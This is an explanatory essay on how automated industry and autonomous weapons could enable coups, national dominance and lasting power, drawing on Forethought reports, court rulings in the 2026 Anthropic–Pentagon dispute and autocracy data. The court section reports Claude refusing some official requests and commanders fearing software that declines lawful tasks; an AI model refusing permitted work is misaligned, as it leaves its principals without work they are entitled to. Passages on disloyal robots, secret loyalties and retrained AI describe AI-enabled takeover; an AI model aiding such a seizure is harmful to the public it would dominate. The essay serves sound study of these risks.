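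A leader who can dismiss officers can keep replacing them until he finds one who agrees. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy, but the next official in line carried out the order. If an autonomous military needed only five people to approve its orders, a leader would have far fewer people to bribe or replace than in an army of thousands of soldiers. The safeguard would work better if legislators or judges appointed some of the five. In wartime, commanders would press for fewer approvals because each one takes time.

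Buying robots from several manufacturers would limit the damage that any one of them could do. This would fail if all the manufacturers used the same company's AI to design their products, so Forethought wants the AI to come from several independent projects too. It could also fail because, as Davidson argues, a disloyal tenth of the robots might win if the rest did nothing.

That problem affects another of the report's proposals, a ban on using autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens. Under the ban, law-abiding robots would stand aside in a domestic crisis, which would help a plotter who had a few disloyal ones. Forethought would let the law-abiding robots fight other AI systems at home. This helps, but only human soldiers could arrest the human plotters, and there might not be many soldiers left. The report also suggests a simple off-switch that does not depend on the robot's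 AI. Whoever held the switch could also disable the defenders, so it would need several holders.

Oversight of factories is the safeguard aimed most directly at integrated production. Forethought argues that governments should regulate machinery by what it could make, rather than by what its owner says it is for. If a plant for civilian robots could quickly switch to weapons, inspectors should treat it almost like an arms factory. This would address the company scenario, in which there is no hostile plan to discover. But in an automated economy, almost every plant might qualify. The inspectors would also normally work for the head of government, who would learn a great deal about companies that might resist him but would not be inspected himself. For that reason, Forethought wants legislators to take part in the oversight.

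Another approach is to train the AI itself to refuse unlawful orders, so that every machine could refuse much as a conscientious soldier might. But somebody would have to decide what the machines should do when the law is unclear, as it often is in a constitutional crisis. If they followed the intentions of the people who wrote their rules, those people would have enormous power. If they deferred to a court or committee, its members could use them to stage a coup of their own. And if they interpreted the text themselves, a clever lawyer might find a loophole. Forethought admits that it has no complete solution and recommends testing the rules beforehand on as many strange cases as possible. Anyone who could retrain the machines could also remove the refusals, so the training process would need to be guarded as closely as the weapons.

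Legislatures have controlled rulers' armies through money for centuries. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time, so a president has to keep asking for more. This control failed in Prussia, where Otto von Bismarck governed from 1862 to 1866 without a budget approved by parliament, kept collecting taxes and spent the money on a larger army. Parliament legalised the spending after the army had beaten Austria. Automation would weaken this control further. Robots would not leave or mutiny over missed pay, as soldiers do, and a ruler whose own mines and factories supplied his weapons would need little from a treasury. Legislators would have to control machinery, energy and computing as well as money.

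A leader who wants to seize power could try to remove these safeguards. Forethought replies that many would-be autocrats act only when they have an easy chance, so even removable safeguards would prevent some attempts. Other powerful people would also object to losing the protection, since none of them can be sure of ending up in charge. This is plausible in ordinary times but less reassuring in a war, when a leader can claim that each safeguard helps the enemy.

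### The Anthropic dispute

Forethought also puts considerable hope in contracts. It argues that a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service on its own, so companies could write limits on military use into their contracts. This idea faced a test in 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had a dispute with the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.

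Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The company argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the Defense Department insisted that it could use what it bought for any lawful purpose and would not let a private seller decide which operations were acceptable. On 27 February, after talks over a contract worth up to $200 million failed, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label governments had previously used only for foreign adversaries, and ordered military contractors to cut ties with it.

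Hegseth had considered the opposite approach a few days earlier. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that he proposed using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to compel Anthropic to supply its technology. The government thus had two strong ways to pressure a leading AI company, and the company could resist only by refusing and going to court. But the government also depended on the company. In March, while the two sides were fighting in court, the Pentagon was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

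The courts have reached opposite conclusions under different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation temporarily in March and permanently on 27 August. The law in her case defined a supply-chain risk narrowly, as an adversary who might sabotage government systems. She found no sign that Anthropic would do so, or that it had secret access to models the government was already using. She concluded that officials had punished the company for criticising them in public.

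On 25 September, however, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold the department's exclusion of Claude. It applied a broader law that covers disruption by "any person", so the government did not have to show hostile intent. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion piece, reports that Claude had refused some official requests involving threat assessments and classified documents. The majority accepted that commanders could reasonably worry about software that might decline a lawful task when they needed it.

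That reasoning creates a problem for AI that refuses unlawful orders. The court was considering limits on lawful tasks and did not say that military software must obey illegal commands. But no developer can build a model that refuses every illegal order and never mistakenly refuses a legal one. A government that disliked refusals of illegal orders could now call the mistaken refusals a security risk. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials made a similar argument to the court about safeguards in general. They argued that no company could promise safe products if any safeguard the department disliked might get the company blacklisted.

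The department's position also has some merit. A company that can decide what an army may do has a share of military power that no voter gave it, and secret loyalties are dangerous because they give someone this kind of influence in a hidden form. Anthropic's limits were at least written down, and the government could read them before it signed. An elected legislature could impose the same limits on every supplier, and with more legitimacy than a company has.

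Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. But even a complete victory would leave contractual limits fragile. Lin herself wrote that the department was "free to select the AI vendor of its choice", so a ban on autonomous weapons in one company's contract lasts only until another capable company agrees to a contract without one.

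## Could one country use it to dominate all the others?

A country that automated its industry first might produce more than the rest of the world combined, but only if it grew very fast and kept others from copying it. Even then, it could dominate countries able to retaliate with nuclear weapons only if it could use its output to disarm them, and nobody knows whether that is possible.

### When bigger economies grow faster

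Countries that grow at the same percentage rate keep their relative sizes. If one economy is twice as large as another and both double every thirty years, the larger one will still be twice as large a century later. In Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world, Tom Davidson argues that an industrial explosion could break this pattern. If technology improved as the machines multiplied, growth would become superexponential, meaning the growth rate would keep rising.

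His illustration uses the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is an economy's starting output, *t* is time and *k* sets how strongly size speeds up growth. At every moment the economy grows at the rate *kY*, so doubling its output also doubles its growth rate. Take an invented value of *k* = 0.01 and two economies that start at 2 and 1. They begin by growing 2 per cent and 1 per cent per period. After 40 periods the larger stands at 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 and the smaller at 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7, so a twofold lead has become a sixfold one. Ten periods later the equation gives the larger economy infinite output, so it must stop applying at some point before then.

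Davidson also expresses a lead in years. If two economies grow at 3 per cent a year and one is 50 per cent larger, the smaller one is about 14 years behind. Suppose the smaller one stays 14 years behind while growth accelerates until output doubles every two years. The leader is then seven doublings ahead, which makes it 128 times as large. In general, a lead of *L* years at a doubling time of *d* years makes the leader 2^(*L*/*d*) times as large.

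This formula shows why a short doubling time is not enough for one country to dominate the others. At Binder's rate of about one doubling a year, a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as its rival. Ten years later it would still produce four times as much, because Binder holds production methods fixed, which keeps the growth rate constant. The ratio keeps growing only if the follower cannot shorten the lead and the doubling time keeps falling, which requires technology to improve as production expands.

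### Trade, missing parts and later splits

Davidson raises several objections to his own argument, the simplest of which is trade. The United States makes about a quarter of the world's output, so if all the other countries traded freely with one another, they would form an economy three times as large and outgrow it. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the others.

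By his figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce just over 50 per cent of world output. He thinks one country might also pass half alone. Britain's share rose from 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900, and if the American economy grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would be about 72 per cent. With the same relative growth, China's would be two thirds. The comparison is loose, since Britain took four centuries and never came near half.

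A second difficulty is that no country can make everything it needs, as today's trade in chips and magnets shows. Davidson replies that if the United States had more than half of world output and stopped trading, every country's output might fall to a third of its former level, but the American share would stay the same. An economy that doubles every year would soon recover from such a fall. He expects the leading country to threaten to stop trading to get better terms, or to end trade gradually.

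The equal fall is doubtful, because being unable to make even a small share of its own inputs can stop a large economy. A country that had 60 per cent of world output but could not make lithography machines could be in a worse position than a small country that made them, at least until the larger country learned to build its own.

Davidson also considers whether a bloc would break up after outgrowing its rivals. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresaw this might refuse to form the bloc. He finds this objection weak, because a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and a national government could stop part of its own economy from splitting off. The point about governments assumes that the government remains stronger than its largest companies.

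### How quickly could rivals copy the leader?

Davidson is least sure about technological diffusion. Inventing something is usually harder than copying it, which is one reason Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades. AI has spread quickly so far. The American economy is about a quarter larger than China's, which would be a lead of some seven years if expressed in time. But the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model comparable to OpenAI's first reasoning model about four months after OpenAI previewed it. Davidson notes that OpenAI's announcement alone, which included a chart of how performance rose with computing power, made such systems much easier to reproduce.

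He also expects the leader's own companies to spread the technology. Suppose American companies had the best AI. Most of the world's factories, machines and manual workers would still be in other countries, so the companies could earn far more by selling their AI abroad than by keeping it at home. American AI might direct German workers in German factories to build robots, which would then build more robots there. Each sale would benefit both buyer and seller but reduce America's share of future output, so only the government would have a reason to prevent it.

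The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has studied how earlier technologies changed the balance of power. His main claim, according to Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, is that countries rise more by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, through many sectors than by dominating a few new industries. Ding says in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* that technologies "only make their mark when they diffuse to a population of potential users". Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the largest industrial power. Ding attributes this partly to how widely American factories adopted machine tools and how many mechanical engineers the country trained.

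Ding's work suggests that the country that invents AGI might not gain the most from it. It doesn't show that leads disappear, because Ding mainly describes how a technology spreads within a country, whereas Davidson's objection is about its spread between countries. A country that put AI into its mines and factories sooner than its rivals could still pull ahead, as the United States once did. Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply the idea across borders in *The Manhattan Trap*, arguing that if AI brings gradual gains, other states will be able to share in them and stay competitive without being at the frontier.

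One reader disputed this when Forethought posted the essay on the online forum LessWrong. The reader argued that leaking, spying and taking products apart all happen at human speed. If the leader's technology advanced a hundred times faster than normal, foreign engineers would still need months or years to copy a product, which would be obsolete by the time they finished. Spying would also become harder, because no human employee would know the secrets.

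Davidson replied that AI would speed up copying too, and that an engineer with the finished product in hand has more clues than its inventor had. He turned out to be imagining a world where Germany can buy AI about as good as America's, while the reader was imagining one where a single country has superhuman AI and everybody else is at least six months behind. Davidson conceded that six months could matter enormously if AI was rapidly improving itself at the time. He compared the gap to having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. But he expects that burst to end, after which others would catch up in AI while the factories were still multiplying.

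The size of the advantage from a lead in AI depends on how fast industry doubles. A six-month lead would make the leader's industry only 1.4 times as large as its rivals' if industry doubles every year, but 64 times as large if it doubles every month. A five-year lead would be dangerous at either speed, but a short lead would give a country industrial dominance only if factories could multiply far faster than estimates from existing factories suggest.

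Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks an American-led bloc is most likely to do this, by extending today's chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. The other possibility is a small group that has seized power at home and can order companies not to sell abroad.

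### Space and a single company

A country could also outgrow the others by taking resources in space that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have a far larger economy than any other. Davidson doesn't claim that expanding into space would create dominance by itself. If a country with 60 per cent of world output took 60 per cent of the resources in space, its share would stay the same. Its share would rise only if the first to arrive could take nearly everything, and Davidson leaves open whether it could. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim the Moon or other celestial bodies but contains no means of enforcing the ban.

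In an appendix, Davidson asks whether a company could do the same. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more than half of the world's physical capital before a competitor caught up. Davidson estimates the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion. If the company started with $1 trillion and had nine months, it would have to double its holdings every month to reach $512 trillion. If its holdings doubled once a year, it would need almost nine years, even if nobody else built anything in the meantime.

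A company has one advantage over a country, which is that its head can forbid any sale that would help competitors. Davidson still thought a company would probably fail. He later decided to count the race from the end of AI's burst of self-improvement, which gives the company better technology and improves its chances, but he did not change his conclusion. Existing companies could also bargain. ASML could refuse a poor offer and wait six months for the second-best AI company to make a better one.

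### A simulation of two rivals

Sytsma simulated two economies, a leader and a follower, to study the same question. He uses "decisive economic advantage" to mean a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer catch up. The model assumes that AI can fully replace workers, works reliably and stays under control. It tracks the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI, how widely it uses AI, and its computing hardware and other capital.

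Without hardware limits, the core of the model comes down to two equations:

yearly change in *x* = λ₁*x* + β*z*

yearly change in *z* = ρ*x* + λ₂*z*.

Here *x* is the lead in quality and *z* is the lead in use. The number β measures how strongly wider use improves the AI, through experience and data, and ρ measures how strongly better AI encourages wider use. If λ₁ and λ₂ are negative, each lead would fade without the other, but both grow if βρ is greater than λ₁λ₂.

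Suppose each lead would fade by about 20 per cent a year, so that λ₁λ₂ is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the leads disappear. If both are 0.3, the product is 0.09 and the leads grow, even though rivals copy at the same rate. Income can have a similar effect when hardware is scarce, because the richer country can buy more of it. If better AI directly speeds up its own improvement, λ₁ is positive and the lead grows on its own.

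Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different values and gave the leader a head start of between three months and two years. In about half the runs, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within twenty years. In about a fifth, the two incomes converged. In the rest, the gap was growing, but so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer at the end.

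This result does not amount to an even chance of dominance, because it depends heavily on the values assumed for λ₁. Sytsma drew λ₁ evenly from a range between −0.3 and 0.5, where positive values mean that a lead in technology reinforces itself. About five runs in eight had positive values, and those runs produced 96 per cent of the hundredfold gaps. Only 82 of the roughly 1,500 other runs, about 5 per cent, reached one. The top of the range comes from estimates of how far automated research might accelerate software, combined with a guess about how much of the gain would stay with the leader. The simulation therefore shows what follows from self-improving AI, but provides little evidence about whether to expect it.

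The model's results on timing are more useful. Sytsma tested what the follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. A strong campaign against the leader's chips, supply chains and construction prevented a hundredfold income gap in 93 per cent of cases where technology did not reinforce itself, but in only 12 per cent of cases where it did. Mild measures taken early generally worked better than severe ones taken late. Sytsma cautions that the model tracks income and leaves out military power, alliances and third countries.

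### Would more output bring victory?

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out during the First World War why numbers can matter so much in battle. If every weapon can fire at any enemy weapon, each side loses weapons at a rate proportional to the number its enemy has left. It follows that

*aA*² − *bB*²

stays constant during the fight, where *A* and *B* are the numbers on each side and *a* and *b* their effectiveness. This is Lanchester's square law.

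Suppose a country with four times its rival's production sends 400 drones against 100 of equal quality. When it has destroyed all 100, it has √(400² − 100²), or about 387, left, so it has lost only about 13. Each of the smaller side's drones would have to be 16 times as effective to make the fight even.

Under the law, the larger side gets its full advantage only if all its weapons fight at once. If the 400 drones arrive in four separate groups of 100, the first group and the defenders destroy each other, and the attacker loses 100 drones instead of 13. A country that had to split its forces to guard several borders or cross an ocean would lose much of its advantage. The law also fits real battles badly. When Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes tested it in 2004 on daily records from Kursk and the Ardennes, neither the square law nor its main alternatives matched the losses well.

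Skill and organisation can outweigh numbers. In May 1940, France and its allies had more tanks than Germany, but Germany concentrated its own at a weak point and defeated France in six weeks. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* that much of the outcome of a war depends on how armies use cover, dispersal and combined arms, and that economic and numerical strength are poor predictors of who won twentieth-century wars. The United States was much richer than North Vietnam and still lost. In the longest and largest wars, however, the side that produced more usually won, as the Allies did against Germany and Japan.

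AI could make human skill less important without making countries more evenly matched. A country that led in AI might have better planning as well as more weapons. But its rival might have more combat experience, which would be valuable if the leader had trained its machines only in simulations.

Better technology may matter more than larger numbers of weapons. In Forethought's 2025 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the idea that twice a rival's output could mean a thirty-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. Economies have typically doubled in about thirty years, so the larger economy would be where its rival might be three decades later. But this holds only if the larger economy grew through better technology, because copying its existing factories would double the number of weapons it could make without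 improving them.

### What rivals could do

Nuclear weapons have weakened the connection between wealth and safety. In an exchange that Davidson posted beneath Forethought's essay, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace noted that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. The United States still cannot dominate either, because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this, but replied that a country with an enormous economic lead would probably develop the technology to remove its rivals' ability to retaliate after an attack.

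Several technologies might prevent a country's enemies from retaliating with nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) mentions sensors that reveal submarines, AI that locates mobile missile launchers, and defences that shoot down any missiles the enemy still launches. An automated industry could build such sensors and interceptors in huge numbers.

The leading country's defences would have to be extremely reliable. Suppose a rival can launch 300 warheads and the defences have an independent 99 per cent chance of stopping each one. The chance of stopping all 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The leading country also could not safely test the whole system, and a single shared flaw could let many warheads through. Even if it thought its defences would probably work, it might not be willing to risk losing its largest cities.

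Deterrence also has limits, because a threat of nuclear retaliation is believable when a country faces conquest but much less so when it is losing export markets or a share of the resources in space. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue others without disturbing the nuclear balance, from a "strategic monopoly" that overturns it. Subnuclear dominance seems easier to reach, and it could still leave most countries, which have no nuclear weapons, unable to defend themselves against the leading state.

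Rivals might also act before the leading country could dominate them. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will sabotage any AI project that threatens to give one of them a monopoly, and that fear of sabotage will deter such projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A rival would start by spying, then secretly corrupt the AI's training, attack power and cooling systems with malware, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. Burying the data centres would offer some protection, but the authors estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and that the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars.

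Deterrence by sabotage (MAIM) suits data centres better than an industrial base. A rival can disable a few large buildings, but thousands of mines, foundries and robot plants would be much harder to stop, and they could repair one another. Sabotage would therefore have to come early, when the leading country could still claim that its factories were only for making cars. Even early sabotage might achieve little. The Stuxnet virus, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a model, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran soon replaced them. States have also considered preventive attacks and decided against them. The United States seriously discussed crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

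Katzke and Futerman argue that the leading country would gain little if spies could steal its work, because rivals would keep pace, but that rivals would have more reason to attack if spies could not. They cite a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the countries that fell behind regularly went to war. Their argument assumes that superintelligence would suddenly give its owner a decisive military advantage, but they do not claim that it would.

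Whether states can avoid such a race depends on how much they value winning it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a one-off game between the United States and China in which both grow fastest if they cooperate, but each does best by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman instead see a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other shows it too. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. But if racing alone were worth 15, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. The two games differ mainly in their assumptions about how dangerous victory is for the winner.

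Weaker states can form alliances too. An alliance works well against a country with a quarter of world output but badly against one with 70 per cent, so it would have to form before the leader grew too large. Its members would also have to agree on which country is the main threat. Some countries would prefer to join the leader in return for robots and protection, and the leader could offer good terms to those whose chips or minerals it needed.

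### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had a lead of this kind between 1945 and 1949. It was the only country with nuclear weapons, it made about half of the world's manufactured goods, and the war had ruined most of its rivals. Yet it did not dominate the Soviet Union. Stalin installed communist governments across Eastern Europe, rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. The United States responded to the blockade by flying food and coal into the city.

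The United States' nuclear monopoly gave it less power than one might expect. It had about nine bombs in 1946 and thirteen in 1947, few aircraft that could carry them, and no way to stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe in response. It had also sent most of its soldiers home because they and their families demanded it. Some people called for using the monopoly while it lasted. Hendrycks and colleagues note that even Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

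The technology then spread, ending the monopoly sooner than Washington expected. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, although American intelligence had considered 1953 the most likely date. The bomb was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb, whose design spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed to Moscow.

A lead in automated industry could be easier to turn into domination than the American nuclear monopoly of the 1940s. Robots might be able to occupy and police territory, which atomic bombs could not do. Self-reproducing factories would widen the lead every month, while the American arsenal grew slowly at first. President Truman also answered to voters and relied on conscripts who wanted to go home, and a ruler with machine soldiers would have neither constraint. But nuclear retaliation is a greater obstacle now, because nine countries have nuclear weapons and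 the Soviet Union had none until 1949.

The United States still gained a great deal of influence from its position. It wrote much of Japan's new constitution, shaped the rules of world trade and finance, and led an alliance that many countries joined willingly. A future leading country might settle for similar influence, which would concentrate power without anything like conquest.

### Would authoritarian states build faster?

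Davidson and MacAskill also discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but win the industrial race that follows. One possible reason is that they could hold down consumption and reinvest more. If two countries started at the same size and grew for ten years at Binder's rates with construction delays, a country that consumed nothing would end up about 15 times as large as one that consumed normally. No government could cut consumption to zero, but one that didn't have to win elections could cut it a lot. It could also clear land and approve power stations without years of hearings.

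The historical record is less favourable to dictatorships. The Soviet Union invested a very large share of its output and grew quickly for some decades, but it wasted much of that investment and later stagnated. AI might plan an economy better than Soviet officials did. A reader of Forethought's podcast page doubted that AI could do everything markets do, because prices also reveal what people want and how much money they would accept for different kinds of work. This objection is weaker when the state is buying weapons. Democracies have also mobilised fast when they felt threatened, as the United States did when it expanded aircraft production after 1940. A foreign state visibly outgrowing them might frighten them enough to do it again.

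### The danger to the leader's own constitution

Katzke and Futerman argue that winning the race could end democracy in the United States. They are replying to the common argument that the alternative to an American victory is a world under Chinese authoritarianism. A system strong enough to overpower foreign armies would also give the few people who controlled it an overwhelming advantage over the rest of the country, including Congress, the courts and the regular armed forces. A race increases this danger because the project has to move fast and in secret, which leaves little time for public debate or oversight. They think good technical control of the AI would not solve the problem, because the system would also have to put constitutional principles above its operators' orders.

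Their argument concerns superintelligence, but Davidson's analysis leads to a similar worry about industry. An open economy with many competing firms would probably share its technology with the world and lose its lead. To prevent that, a government would have to control what companies sell, where they build and who uses their AI, and keep doing so against the companies' interests. This would give it much of the unified control that a leader would need to take power at home. Davidson expects such a policy in two cases, one of which is after a coup.

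Democracies have held such powers before and given them up. During the Second World War the American government rationed goods, set prices and told factories what to make, and it ended most of these controls within about two years of victory. But it still needed its people's work, taxes and votes. When Truman was slow to bring the soldiers home, thousands protested at their bases until the army sped up their return.

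## Could power gained this way become permanent?

Automation could probably help a ruler stay in power longer, because it would reduce several of the usual threats to a dictator's rule. Permanence is a much stronger claim, since a regime could outlast everyone alive today and still collapse within a few centuries. The case for permanence depends on machines that could enforce the same goals for ever without ageing, resigning or changing sides, which no ruler has had so far.

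### Three degrees of irreversibility

Power can be hard to reverse, it can be impossible for any existing actor to reverse, or it can last indefinitely. Writers on the subject often shift between these claims, although each needs different evidence.

Power that is only hard to reverse can still be undone. The Allies ended Nazi rule, but only through a war that killed tens of millions of people. Someone who claims that a regime would be hard to remove only needs to estimate what its opponents would have to spend or suffer, and can draw on many historical comparisons.

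Showing that no existing actor can reverse a regime means considering everyone who might try, including foreign governments, officers, engineers, heirs and a population acting together. It also means considering the ruler, who could resign or change the rules. Each would have to fail even if willing to accept enormous losses. North Korea would not meet this standard, because the United States could probably overthrow its government but is unwilling to accept the losses.

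A claim that power will last indefinitely covers people not yet born, technologies not yet invented and accidents nobody foresees. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) trace how AI might cause a catastrophe and which barriers would have to fail. They point out that a society's failure to recover by some date shows only that it had not recovered by then. Anyone who calls the society's loss permanent must also explain why every realistic means of correcting it would stay unavailable.

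Their accounting helps to keep the claims apart. Adapted to a seizure of power, it becomes

*P*(permanent loss) = *P*(seizure) × (1 − *Q*) + *P*(permanent loss without a seizure),

where *Q* is the chance that people avoid permanent loss after a seizure. With invented figures of 10 per cent for the seizure and 80 per cent for *Q*, the first term comes to 2 per cent. Evidence about coups helps to estimate the chance of a seizure but tells us very little about *Q*. The last term covers the gradual route, in which people hand decisions to machines until they can no longer take them back. Delegation alone does not amount to this, in Sienicki and Sienicki's view, as long as people can still replace the machines or revise the arrangement.

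The answer also depends on how lock-in is defined. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on LessWrong, puts its timescale at centuries, millennia or longer. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), Will MacAskill objects to definitions that require a state of affairs to be inescapable, because they leave out rulers who could change course but never choose to. He prefers a definition from "AGI and Lock-in", by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Under that definition, a feature becomes locked in at a given moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards.

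On that definition, a government can fall without ending the lock-in. If one country came to dominate the world, its form of government might change many times, yet the distant future might still differ from the one a rival would have produced. This claim is very hard to check against history. Whether rulers and regimes survive is easier to check, because political scientists have tallied how they end.

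### How autocracies have ended

In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz recorded 280 autocratic regimes in countries with more than a million people between 1946 and 2010. They define a regime by the rules that determine which group leaders come from and who can influence those leaders. By this definition, Iran had one autocratic regime under the Shah and his father, and a different one after the clerics took over in 1979. A count based only on whether Iran was a democracy would treat the two as one continuous autocracy.

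Only about 45 per cent of leadership changes in these autocracies also ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy. A regime can therefore long outlast its dictator, and autocracy can outlast the regime. Geddes and colleagues calculate that treating every change of leader as a change of regime underestimates the stability of autocracies by about 50 per cent, while counting only transitions to democracy overestimates their survival by 100 per cent.

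The data cover 280 regimes over 4,587 country-years between 1946 and 2010, an average of about 16 years each. This average understates how long regimes last, because some began before 1946 and several dozen were still in power in 2010. If all 280 had ended during the period, the rate of collapse would have been 6.1 per cent a year. Excluding those that survived, it was about 5 per cent.

Some kinds of authoritarian regime last much longer than others. In a 1999 article, Geddes found that military regimes lasted about nine years on average, regimes built around one person about fifteen, and single-party regimes about twenty-three. Single-party regimes may last longer because they give ambitious people a reason to wait their turn. These findings count somewhat against the idea that undivided control makes a regime durable, although a ruler who reliably controlled autonomous machines would have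 less need to keep ambitious people happy.

Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) counts 303 individual dictators who left office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, or about two thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. These figures leave out dictators who died naturally or handed over power under their own rules.

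Totalitarian regimes may end differently from other dictatorships. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes their fall mainly to war, resistance and failed succession. Nazi Germany and the Khmer Rouge lost wars, and the Soviet Union collapsed under a successor who tried to reform it. There are too few cases for useful percentages, but a fully automated dictatorship might be more like these states than like a typical military junta. If so, it would gain less from being safe from coups than Svolik's totals suggest.

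### Which of these dangers would automation remove?

Automating the army would remove most of the people who carry out ordinary coups, but anyone who could change the machines' orders might still be able to stage a coup. Even if only the ruler could change those orders, someone might coerce or impersonate him.

Splits among the elite would become less dangerous if the ruler no longer needed an elite. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups suggests that the new ruler could replace even the closest allies with loyal AI systems after taking power. But those allies would expect this. A finance minister or security chief who expected to become useless within two years would have good reason to move against the ruler before then. The transition could therefore be more dangerous for the ruler than either the old system or the new one.

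Automation would weaken popular revolt, because people who no longer supply labour, taxes or soldiers have lost most of their leverage. Assassination would remain a danger, since an assassin needs to reach only one person, and small drones might make that easier. A ruler whose machines watched everybody could probably reduce the risk, but would then rely even more on the machines.

A dictator's death rarely brings down his regime quickly. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz examined 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in 92 per cent of cases. But over a longer period, a new leader may change the state in ways his predecessor would have hated. Francisco Franco chose Juan Carlos to continue his dictatorship in Spain, and within three years of Franco's death the country had held free elections and adopted a democratic constitution. Autonomous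 production and military forces would not stop a successor from changing course. Only a longer-lived ruler, or AI that kept enforcing a dead ruler's wishes, would remove that risk to the regime.

Military defeat would remain possible as long as the regime had capable rivals. A self-sufficient arms industry would help a country withstand a siege or a long war. A country that had outgrown all others would have little to fear from their armies, but a dictator who had taken over only a medium-sized country would still have to worry about foreign armies.

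Economic failure would take different forms in an automated economy. There would be no strikes or demoralised workers, and the owner might not care if consumers went short. But the economy could still run out of a vital input, invest in the wrong things for years, or stop because of a software fault. Geddes and colleagues note that earlier studies underestimated how far economic crises threaten dictatorships, because they counted a collapse only when democracy followed. Counting this way would be especially misleading for an automated state, because one controller would most likely be replaced by another.

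### The arithmetic of survival

If a regime has the same chance *h* of collapsing every year, its chance of lasting *n* years is

(1 − *h*)*ⁿ*.

A regime with a 5 per cent chance of ending each year, close to the postwar average, has about an 8 per cent chance of lasting 50 years. If the annual chance is 0.1 per cent, the regime has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years, but almost no chance of lasting 10,000.

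| Yearly chance of collapse | Chance of lasting 50 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 1% | 61% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 95% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 90% | 37% |

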